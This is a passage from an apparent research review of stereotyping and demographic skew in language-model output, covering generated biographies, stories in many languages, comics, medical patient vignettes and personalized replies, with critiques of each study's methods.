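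The score is less convincing than the words it is based on. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns before comparing the lists, but the first version of their paper doesn't mention removing names, and its lists for software engineers include Jason, Emily and Priya. Two lists of women's names will be close to each other however the women are described, so the scores could differ even if the models gave women and men identical careers and personalities.

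### When a compliment is a stereotype

Hardly any of these words are insults. Cheng and colleagues also found mostly positive words, perhaps because of OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, but some of them combined into familiar stereotypes such as the "strong, resilient Black woman". A filter for hostile language would not catch these portrayals.

In the biographies that Mickel and colleagues collected, words for empathy, care, resilience, inspiration and academic success were distinctive of women in more occupations than they were of men. "Yoga" was distinctive only of women, and words for sports such as golf and basketball only of men. Contrary to the stereotype, family words were more typical of men. Mickel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tried to correct the usual association.

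They argue that praise for resilience makes hardship seem like the individual's problem to overcome and takes attention away from its causes. That is a fair criticism when every female engineer's biography has her battling impostor syndrome and none of the men's do. It is less persuasive for words about academic success, since plenty of people would be glad to have "award" and "Oxford" in their biographies. Some of the categories also overlap. "Compassionate" and "empathetic" count towards both empathy and advocacy, so those two results partly measure the same thing. Without biographies by human writers for comparison, it is hard to know whether the models exaggerate a pattern in real profiles or just repeat it.

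Compliments can also reveal low expectations. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a Llama 3.1 story about career growth. The sentence praises Margaret, but it makes sense only if readers expect older women not to want a change.

Sojib and colleagues collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. A third of the prompts specified an older adult, a third a younger adult and a third just "a person", who was usually about 30 in the stories. Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded who helped the main character and who solved the main problem. Younger people helped in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while people of the same age helped in 8%. Older characters solved the problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger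 characters, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The models repeatedly surrounded older people with younger relatives who knew better, though they didn't clearly portray older people as incapable. In one Gemini story, a daughter renovates her father's house for his safety. In another, a smart refrigerator locks the protein drawer "for your protection". Technology helped older characters with pills and small print, whereas a younger one taught himself to program during lunch breaks. Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, so an older woman who asked it for a story would have been unlikely to get one about a woman like herself.

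The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. They asked, for example, for a story about online banking "for an older adult", which could mean a story about an older person or one for an older person to read. A model that interpreted it the second way might have written something like a gentle lesson in online banking. That would still reflect an assumption, but about what older readers need rather than how older people live.

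Psychologists call this combination of kindness and low expectations benevolent ageism. It fits the Stereotype Content Model, which holds that people judge groups by how warm and how competent they seem. Older people typically seem warm but not very competent, so they get pity and help they didn't ask for. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used the same theory to design survey questions in English. Both people and language models gave more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. The stereotypes also appeared in the models' creative writing.

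Nonbinary people are often stereotyped as if their gender were the most important thing about them. In Cheng and colleagues' results, the words that distinguished nonbinary people included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations". A nonbinary plumber who asks for a profile of someone like them may get an essay on gender norms with little about plumbing.

### What 23 models have in common

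StereoTales, which Le Jeune and colleagues released in May 2026, looks for stereotypes without listing them in advance. Each prompt combines one of 79 traits of a main character, such as "senior" or "high income", with one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages, and each of 23 models answered every prompt once, producing about 650,000 stories. Three language models then extracted the main character's other traits from each story, and the researchers tested which traits went together unusually often.

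Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 such associations. The 247 raters in the UK judged on a five-point scale whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, with about eight people rating each association. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, and about 15% met that standard. Each association is a pattern across many stories, so this doesn't mean that 15% of the stories were harmful, and each story behind a harmful association may be pleasant.

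| The prompt specified | The model tended to add | Models with this association |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary | A job in the arts or creative industries | 23 of 23 |
| Jewish | A job in finance | 12 of 23 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 of 23 |
| Woman | An administrative job | 3 of 23 |

The models had from 20 harmful associations (MiniMax M2.5) to 45 (Gemini 3 Flash), and each also had around 200 harmless ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users ranked higher tended to have slightly more harmful ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which Le Jeune and colleagues attribute to similar training data and tuning. Differences between companies were too small to be conclusive.

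The count could miss some progress, though, because it includes every significant association with a lift of at least 2, regardless of strength. A trait that is twice as common in a group as it is overall counts the same as one that is ten times as common, so a developer could greatly weaken a stereotype without lowering the count. The results show that these associations persist in larger and more capable models, but they don't show whether the associations are as strong as before.

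Le Jeune and colleagues treat the count behind the 15% as a lower bound because all their raters lived in the UK. Most of the team, including the lead authors, work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing. They have published the stories, ratings and code, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with different raters.

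### Another language, another target

The same model can stereotype different people depending on the language of the prompt. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that Le Jeune and colleagues connect with developing countries. Other harmful associations, such as the link between poverty and disability, appeared in all ten languages.

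About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two languages. Small samples may partly explain this, since each trait was held fixed in only 36 stories per model and language. An association of moderate strength could easily be statistically significant in Dutch but fall just short in French. Harmless associations may have appeared in more languages partly because many of them, such as "senior" with "retired", are very strong.

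A second test gives better evidence that the targets change with the language. For each language, Le Jeune and colleagues listed the identities that its speakers usually treat as the norm and those of protected minorities. They then compared how many harmful associations the models produced about each group in that language and in others. Where the differences were statistically significant, the models generally produced fewer harmful associations about the local majority and more about local minorities.

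Christians were an exception. The models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages where Christianity is the majority religion than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues think the models associate "Christian" with a particular kind of Christian, which in English is often a working-class immigrant from Latin America. If so, the stereotype is about class and migration rather than religion. But their method counts pairs of traits, so it can't show which trait is responsible.

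A developer who checks only English stories will learn little about what a model writes in Hindi. This affects any Hindi speaker who belongs to a local minority, because English-speaking testers may never see the stereotypes that person is most likely to meet.

### The part a nationality gets

A character's nationality can determine their role in a story as well as their traits. Nguyen and colleagues found that foreign characters in the older models' American stories had the weaker role 8,919 times and the stronger role 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Some of this imbalance comes from the prompts, which specified "an American doctor" or "an American star student" but left the weaker character's nationality open. A model could therefore give the stronger character a foreign background only by making them, for example, Nigerian-American.

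Foreign characters in the weaker role were much rarer in GPT-4.1 Nano's stories about 195 countries than in the older models' stories. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the change of model is not the reason, because with prompts about the United States such characters appeared in 1.4% of the newer model's stories, close to the 1.8% they report for the older models. But the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 older stories, and only half of those had a stronger and a weaker role. Among those 250,000, the figure is about 3.6%, so the newer model may well have made a difference.

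The parts characters play are more revealing than the ratio. The older stories had 150 possible parts, such as the patient in a story about a doctor. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries whose characters tended to get the same parts, and measured the variety of parts in each group with Shannon entropy. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of parts, which is how many equally common parts would produce the same variety.

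| Countries | Most common part | Share of the group's characters | Effective number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom a software developer mentors | 59.3% | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of a doctor | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of a nurse | 50.5% | 8 |
| France, Germany, Japan, Brazil and ten others | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 19 |
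| China, Mexico, South Korea and four others | Struggling student in a foreign language class | 17.7% | 25 |

Grouping countries by the roles their characters share inevitably produces some concentration of roles. Even so, a French character could be a friend, a partner or a student, while a Guatemalan was usually ill. In one GPT-4 story, an American cardiologist uses equipment she brought from home to save an unnamed girl in a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala. In a Claude 2.0 story, Juan has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, so Sara, the star student, offers to help him.

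The few foreign characters in the stronger role had a narrow range too. Italians made up 42% of them, and in all but two of their stories they taught someone to cook Italian food.

Giving a character from a poorer country the stronger role removed the American rescuer but not the stereotypes. Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 Nano's stories about countries in the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly developing nations, with its stories about other countries. "Mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of the first set, and "final exam" and "star student" of the second. The mango trees are unsurprising, since mangoes grow in many Group of 77 countries. The absence of exams is harder to excuse, because every country got the same prompts about students. But the comparison is based on a few dozen phrases from one small model.

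### One plot for 236 countries

When a prompt specified only a nationality, the plot hardly changed between countries. Rettberg and Wigers read their 11,800 stories from GPT-4o-mini as versions of a single story, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people are losing touch with their traditions, and brings them together, often by organizing a festival. In the American version, a woman leaves her stressful city job and saves her home town. In one Ghanaian story, young people are absorbed in their smartphones, and the main character teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some of the Indian characters leave their village for an education, but many return.

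The model added national symbols, such as olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. It left out most romance and toned down real conflicts. Rettberg and Wigers regard the shared plot as a form of bias separate from surface stereotypes. The characters all want the same thing, but counting symbols or characters would not show this. The symbols would make the stories look diverse, and every country would appear equally represented, with 50 stories each.

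How far this applies to other models or prompts is uncertain. Rettberg and Wigers used one small model and one unusual prompt wording, "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", which may encourage stories that sound like national folklore. They also note that commercial formulas such as Hallmark films produced very similar stories long before AI. Human writers use many formulas, though, while GPT-4o-mini seemed to use only one.

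Rettberg and Wigers think the model's Norwegian stories reproduce outsiders' view of Norwegians, but they had no stories by Norwegians to compare them with. A stronger test would collect accounts from members of a group and from outsiders imagining that group, and see which the model's output resembles more. Nguyen and colleagues write that models given an identity reproduce outsiders' stereotypes more than members' own experience, and also understate the differences between members. Part of the evidence they cite is a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Even a description taken from a real member's account can hide those differences, since one Norwegian's life may be quite unlike another's.

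### Photographs and comics

The output format also affects how much of a stereotype becomes visible. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave image models 140 prompts in English and Korean. Each prompt described two people, such as a truck driver and an optometrist, and something one of them had done, such as failing to help with an event, without specifying which person did it. They requested every scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and collected about 2,400 images from six models. They then labelled each image by hand as following the stereotype, contradicting it or leaving unclear which person did it.

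Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google followed the stereotype in 25.9% of photographs, 35.5% of storyboards and 44.1% of comics. The other two, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, nearly always produced ambiguous images, but mainly because they followed the prompts poorly.

Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats bring out more bias. Judging by their figures, though, comics seem to have led the models to give an answer more often, and those answers were less one-sided than in photographs. A photograph can show two people standing next to each other, whereas a comic has to show someone failing. In the commercial models, images that left the question open fell from about 62% of photographs to 18% of comics, so those that contradicted the stereotype must have risen from about 12% to 38%. Among images that gave an answer, the share that followed the stereotype therefore fell from roughly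 69% to 54%. Readers still see more stereotypes in the comics, but also far more characters who defy them.

The labels record only who did what, but the comics also gave reasons. The truck driver failed to help because he was confused or incompetent, while the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule. An image in which the optometrist fails would count as contradicting the stereotype, even though it gives the professional an excuse that the driver never gets. Some comics included captions meant to correct a stereotype, for example by explaining that people of any shape eat vegetables, but these captions draw attention to the stereotype they deny.

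## What do generated patient cases get wrong?

A generated patient case, or vignette, usually describes a believable patient, but a set of them tends to show the wrong mix of people. In a large set of cases, nearly all the patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, are Black, and most of those with heart failure are men. This error is easier to measure in patient cases than in love stories because the cases can be compared with real people who have the disease. That comparison doesn't settle whether a teaching case should match those people.

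### Why generate a patient?

Medical teachers need a lot of cases, and good ones take expert time to write. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies that used language models for some of this work. The models wrote multiple-choice exam questions about a patient in 28 of the studies, vignettes in 22 and scripts for simulations in 18. Simulations often rely on actors, who are expensive to recruit and train, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes virtual patients as easier to scale up. Researchers also generate patient records as synthetic data. The notes in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), for example, are partly for testing software that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital.

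Of the 62 studies in the review that evaluated their materials, only eight looked for bias. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* describes a course in which students used generated cases that had not been systematically audited for demographic bias.

### 966 patients out of 1,000

Most later work follows a method from Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They chose 18 conditions, some about equally common in all demographic groups and others not, and wrote ten prompts asking for a short description of a patient, including demographic details. They ran each prompt 100 times per condition on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and compared the 1,000 patients generated for each condition with published US figures.

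Of 1,000 sarcoidosis patients generated by GPT-4, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were both. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. It seems to have overrepresented Black people and women separately, rather than Black women in particular, since choosing race and gender independently would have produced about 807 Black women. Among patients whose gender GPT-4 stated, women made up 97% of those with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis. Both diseases are more common in women, but not to that extent. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common.

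Zack and colleagues also tried to correct the demographic mix of patients by changing the prompt. The mix changed little when they asked GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group. When they asked it to avoid bias, it generated too many women and Black patients for every disease.

### Reasoning models did no better

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. It used the same 18 conditions, with ten prompts and 100 runs per prompt, for 36,000 vignettes in total. The table gives each group's median error in percentage points across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets. Positive numbers mean the models wrote too many patients from that group.

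| | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| Hispanic patients | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian patients | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| White patients | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |
| Conditions more than 20 points off for at least one race | 14 of 18 (78%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
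| Conditions more than 20 points off for gender | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |

GPT-4's error had exceeded 20 points in 12 of the 18 conditions for race and in 12 for gender, and its median error for Black patients was +15. The newer models were therefore about as inaccurate as GPT-4 on gender and worse on race. The 20-point threshold is more informative than the significance tests, because with 1,000 cases per condition even a small error would be statistically significant.

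This is good evidence that reasoning doesn't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that it makes the problem worse. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning GPT-4 alongside the new models. Their prompts also specified a US population, unlike the main prompts in the GPT-4 study. They argue that this should have brought the newer models closer to US figures, but Zack and colleagues had found that mentioning the United States made little difference. Missing data could matter more, because if GPT-4 left out the patient's race more often than the newer models did, that alone would lower its share of Black patients. The models also differ in much more than reasoning. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in one model, as Apsel and Jones did with Claude Opus 4.1.

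### "More prevalent in"

To see how the model chose patients' identities, Docking and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes. The reasoning about identity included associations between diseases and groups, with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but no figures. Docking and colleagues suggest that this reasoning may strengthen the stereotype. They call the analysis exploratory, and 20 vignettes out of 18,000 from one model can't establish a cause. A model's written reasoning also doesn't necessarily show what determined its answer.

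Still, the reasoning they describe contains a real mistake. A disease can be more common in a group although most patients don't belong to it. If a group makes up a share f of the population and gets the disease at r times everyone else's rate, its share of the patients is

rf / (rf + 1 − f)

If a group is 13% of the population and has a condition at three times the rate of everyone else, it makes up about 31% of patients (0.39/(0.39 + 0.87)). A model that always makes the patient a member of that group would be wrong about the other 69%, even though the condition is more prevalent in the group. The group's rate would have to be almost seven times that of everyone else for it to make up half of the patients.

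Giving a model better figures may not be enough, because it still has to write one patient at a time. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) told five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign demographics according to real US distributions and to avoid stereotypes. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases. For every disease, the racial distribution in each model's cases differed significantly from the real one. GPT-4o had the same difficulty in Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test.

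### The man with heart failure

Docking and colleagues found that the models consistently exaggerated whichever gender was already in the majority, but men also dominate generated cases of diseases that affect both genders about equally. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, had GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases, 1,000 for each of 15 cardiovascular conditions. Men were 901 of GPT-4's 1,000 heart failure patients, compared with about half of real ones, and 878 of its 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, compared with 49% of real ones. Mode collapse alone can't easily account for this, since an even split has no majority to exaggerate, so GPT-4 must already have associated these conditions with men.

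GPT-4o was only partly better than GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote too many male patients for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19 points, and wrote too many female patients for the other four, by an average of 17. Its average error, regardless of direction, was therefore about 18 points, down from at least 28 for GPT-4. GPT-4o did little better on heart attacks, if at all. Men made up 927 of its 1,000 heart attack patients, compared with about 61% of real ones. Krieger and colleagues chose conditions in which they were likely to find bias, so these averages may not apply to heart disease in general.

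Errors can also go against the stereotype. In a small test reported in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (Agrawal, 2024), 18 of the 100 breast cancer patients that Microsoft's Bing Chat generated were men, although men account for less than 1% of real cases. A student who saw those cases would also get a misleading idea of the disease, even if the set looked inclusive.

### John Smith, aged 47

When the prompt names no disease, the default patients can be even less varied. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two small OpenAI models for 250 UK patients each, without specifying who they should be. Among the patients whose names made their gender clear, 64.7% were men with the older model, GPT-3.5, and 92.8% with the newer one, which the paper calls GPT-4-mini and which seems to be GPT-4o mini from July 2024.

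The newer model's 250 patients shared only nine full names. It used the first name John 186 times and the surname Smith 211 times, and 71% of its patients were between 45 and 49. Neither model generated a patient under 25 or over 56. A medical student who practised on these cases would never see a child, a pregnant teenager or a frail 80-year-old.

Software that estimates ethnicity from names classed 74.4% of the GPT-3.5 patients as White British, exactly the same share as in the census, but found no Black or Asian patients. Names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, and the software could not analyse the newer model's cohort because it had too few names.

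Veenhuizen and O'Malley compared both cohorts with the census for England and Wales, not with people who see a doctor. For age, this probably makes the models look better than they are. Older people need more medical care than their share of the population suggests, and the models left them out entirely.

### One textbook patient, or a thousand

Many of these cases are defensible as teaching examples. A teacher introducing sarcoidosis needs a case that students will recognize and remember, not a random draw from hospital records. If being Black raises the risk, a Black patient conveys something true about the disease. Docking and colleagues accept that the models may be writing prototypes rather than representative samples. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* reports that none of the earlier studies it covers that used language models to write vignettes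 aimed to capture patient characteristics across a whole population. Human experts write too few cases to show the full range of patients, and Zack and colleagues point to biases in existing teaching materials. Neither they nor Docking and colleagues compared the generated cases with human-written ones, so textbook cases might be just as unrepresentative.

The defence works for a single case with a real prototype. But heart failure has no typical gender, so making the patient male teaches nothing about who gets it. Even for sarcoidosis, the useful prototype is mostly the symptoms, scans and test results, which can stay the same while the patient's identity varies.

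It fails when the same prototype appears again and again. Take the disease from the earlier example, in which a group with three times the usual risk accounts for 31% of patients. If 97% of the cases in a course come from that group, a student who treats them as a fair sample would infer a relative risk of

(0.97/0.03) / (0.13/0.87) ≈ 216

People who aren't Black make up 69% of real sarcoidosis patients but 3% of the patients in GPT-4's teaching cases. This gap can arise without any teacher making a bad choice. If 100 lecturers each ask GPT-4 for one sarcoidosis case, each gets a sensible example of what the disease can look like, but about 97 of the 100 patients are Black. Together, the cases suggest to students that other people rarely get the disease.

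If almost every exam question about sarcoidosis features a Black patient, students can learn to answer correctly from the patient's race without interpreting the scan. They may then miss the disease in a White man. The defence hardly applies to synthetic data, because software that predicts hospital stays needs testing on something like a hospital's actual patients, and textbook examples are a poor substitute.

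### Patients with every symptom

A generated patient may not even be a good prototype of the illness. In *The Average Patient* (2026), researchers had 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, complete psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a given severity of illness. One was the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 18 could come from nine answers of 2, or from six answers of 3 and three of 0. Real patients with the same total differ in their symptoms, with one sleeping badly and another feeling worthless.

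The models' answers were much closer to nine 2s. Among responses with the same total, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients' answers, depending on the model and questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, at totals of 15 or more, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of the questions, compared with 10% to 15% for people. Averaging patients this way produces a person with moderate levels of every symptom, whom a clinician may rarely meet.

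The study also used data from an experiment in which uninjured students pretended to have been injured, supposedly to get a tuition discount. On a trauma questionnaire, the pretenders answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, so people faking an illness evidently still leave some symptoms out. For models playing injured students, the ratio was at most 0.37.

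If every simulated patient has a symptom, a trainee can't practise noticing when it's absent, and no one can test whether an AI interviewer notices. Having the model put a real patient's symptom profile into words restored between half and two thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

Simulated patients can look plausible individually but form an unrealistic population, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) collected 28,800 simulated assessments from four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7. Of the patients with elevated depression scores, 97.3% satisfied a basic diagnostic rule about which symptoms depression must include. But 18.2% of all the simulated patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults, and the models did not reproduce the real differences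 between Black and White people or between Hispanic and White people. Part of the excess depression may come from the prompts, because half of them presented the person as a clinical intake record, and people who come for an assessment tend to be more depressed than the average adult.

### A diagnosis without a scan

The vignette tests name a disease and check which patients the model describes. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tests the reverse in three leading models from the first half of 2026. Its prompts give the patient's age, sex and race, and ask for a diagnosis from a medical image that Vohra never attached. The model should point out that the image is missing.

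GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis from a nonexistent chest X-ray for 32-year-old Black men and women, in 77 of 100 responses for each group. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 43 responses for the men and 13 for the women, and declined to diagnose any other group. One of its answers read "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely named a disease.

Vohra notes that this test can't separate a stereotype from knowledge of who gets the disease. Such knowledge could explain why GPT-5.4 names sarcoidosis more often for Black patients, but the size of the difference is harder to justify. Sarcoidosis is rare in every group, so hardly any young Black people who have a chest X-ray will have it. GPT-5.4 also named it in 53 responses for young White women, which suggests that the model overuses the diagnosis in general as well as linking it to race.

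Claude's responses depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Claude diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer, in 94 of 100 responses when told that a 65-year-old White man had sent a picture of a "skin mole". When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead, Claude declined every time, so an audit using only that wording would have found no problem.

These conditions were artificial, since the models were told that an image was attached and had to answer in a fixed format. The results show that the associations behind the stereotyped vignettes persist in some 2026 models. Finding out how often those models would write a Black patient in an ordinary sarcoidosis case would require repeating the vignette test.

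### When only the patient changes

A skewed set of cases would matter more if the same associations affected diagnosis. To test this, Zack and colleagues changed only the patient's race or gender in 19 teaching cases. In seven of them, the change significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One case was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by mononucleosis, a common viral infection. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every White patient, but for only 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the other 18 in each group, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

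No group did worse in every case, and some differences didn't follow a familiar prejudice. GPT-4 rated White men as more likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian patients to be exaggerating their pain. But it rated Black men as more likely than women of any group to be abusing a prescription painkiller.

Krieger and colleagues used 50 real hospital notes instead of teaching cases. They made a male and a female version of each note and asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis ranked significantly lower for women in eight notes and lower for men in three. The largest difference was for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, which ranked 6.2 on average for the man and 9.1 for the woman. In four of the 11 affected notes, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman.

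These results show that gender alone can change GPT-4o's diagnoses, but not that women do worse overall. If each of the 11 differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. Some of the differences are also tiny, such as the average ranks of 3.03 and 3.06 for coronary artery disease. For two of the heart attack and heart muscle cases, both averages were above 10 on a list of ten, so GPT-4o often missed the diagnosis altogether for both genders. A lower rank for a woman can also be reasonable when a condition is more common in men, as aortic aneurysms are, but it still works against a woman who has the condition.

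Findings differ on how large the problem is. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, includes one study in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that researchers testing for bias rarely report how often answers change when the same question is asked again. In one audit it cites, adding a demographic label changed 20.3% of the answers to medical questions. If repeating the unchanged questions would have changed 15%, the label would account for much less than it seems. Zack and colleagues and Krieger and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating every version of a prompt many times.

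With newer models, the effects can be small. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, researchers collected 25,380 recommendations from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, based on 705 dental X-rays. All three models changed some recommendations when only the patient's race or sex changed. But on scales such as how invasive the treatment should be, the largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent categories. A shift that small would seldom change the advice to a particular patient.

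A skewed case or diagnosis would harm a real patient only if a clinician saw it and treated someone differently because of it, and none of these experiments included that step. Krieger and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating. They did not measure delays in treatment, and a doctor who sees an aneurysm ninth on the list instead of sixth may order the same scan.

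## What changes when the text is written for one particular person?

A parent may ask a chatbot for a story for her daughter, and a clinic may ask for a leaflet for male patients. Some chatbots also remember the user's name from earlier conversations. Any of these details can change the text, even if the user only meant to say who would read it.

### Changing one fact

Researchers test for this by keeping the request the same, changing one fact about the reader or the subject, and comparing the results. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, uses a standard definition called counterfactual fairness, which for generated text amounts to

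P(output | request, woman) = P(output | request, man)

for every possible output. The definition compares probabilities, so a single pair of different replies proves very little.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, illustrate this with a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects to a share p of women and a share q of men, and engineering projects to everyone else. If someone picks one woman's reply and one man's reply at random, the pair fits the stereotype with probability p(1 − q) and reverses it with probability (1 − p)q. The study subtracts the second from the first:

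p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

If 50% of women and 50% of men get education projects, a quarter of the pairs look sexist, another quarter look sexist in the opposite direction, and the net rate is 0. If 60% of women and 40% of men get them, 36% of the pairs look sexist and 16% look sexist in the opposite direction, so the net rate is 20 percentage points.

### A user called Mary

When Eloundou and colleagues studied how users' names affect ChatGPT's replies, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. They generated replies to 1.1 million real prompts, mostly from late 2023, using names typical of women and men and of four racial groups. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all now old. GPT-4o judged whether each pair of replies reflected a harmful stereotype, without being told which reply was for whom. When the researchers had earlier included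 that information, GPT-4o rated almost any difference as harmful, even after they swapped the labels.

On a random sample of prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies to women and men, or between racial groups.

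These rates are more reassuring about gender than about race, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's on gender (a correlation of 0.86) but much less well on comparisons between Hispanic and White names (0.34). OpenAI was also testing its own products on private chats, so outsiders can repeat the method but not check the results.

A name had little effect on who appeared in a story. GPT-4o compared pairs of stories by GPT-4o mini, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, and judged which used female pronouns for the main character more often. It picked the story for the woman's name in 52.7% of cases, counting a tie as half. If each story either has a female main character or doesn't, the 2.7 points above 50% are half the difference between the two groups, so female main characters were about 5 percentage points more common in stories for women's names. A male nurse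 whose name the chatbot knew would therefore have had only a slightly better chance of a male main character, and the chatbot could not have inferred from his name that he had a husband.

The test measures differences between users, so it can't detect a default that applies to everyone. A model that gave every user the story about Sarah and Marcus would have a net rate of zero. Eloundou and colleagues similarly note that a chatbot that never replies has no name bias.

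"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found that, in the tasks it compared, harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer in the finished models than in versions from before reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. The paper credits post-training with reducing bias, which may well be right, but less varied output can also lower the net rate of harmful stereotypes. If 90% of women and 80% of men get the same answer, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, as in the typicality-bias calculation with γ = 2, raises those shares to about 99% and 94%. The gap roughly halves, although both groups see less variety.

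Tests that change only the name also miss the effects of how people write. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 answered less accurately for users with weaker English.

### A story for a daughter or a son

Stating the reader's gender in the request has a small but consistent effect. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, using prompts that differed only in the child's gender, the storyteller's role (such as mother or uncle) and the country the family came from. With 12 roles, 35 countries and five attempts at each combination, they planned 67,200 stories and kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs.

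They then counted words from published lists. "Agency" words are about pursuing goals and achieving things, and "communion" words are about warmth and relationships.

| Type of word | Per 1,000 words, for daughters | Per 1,000 words, for sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
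| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

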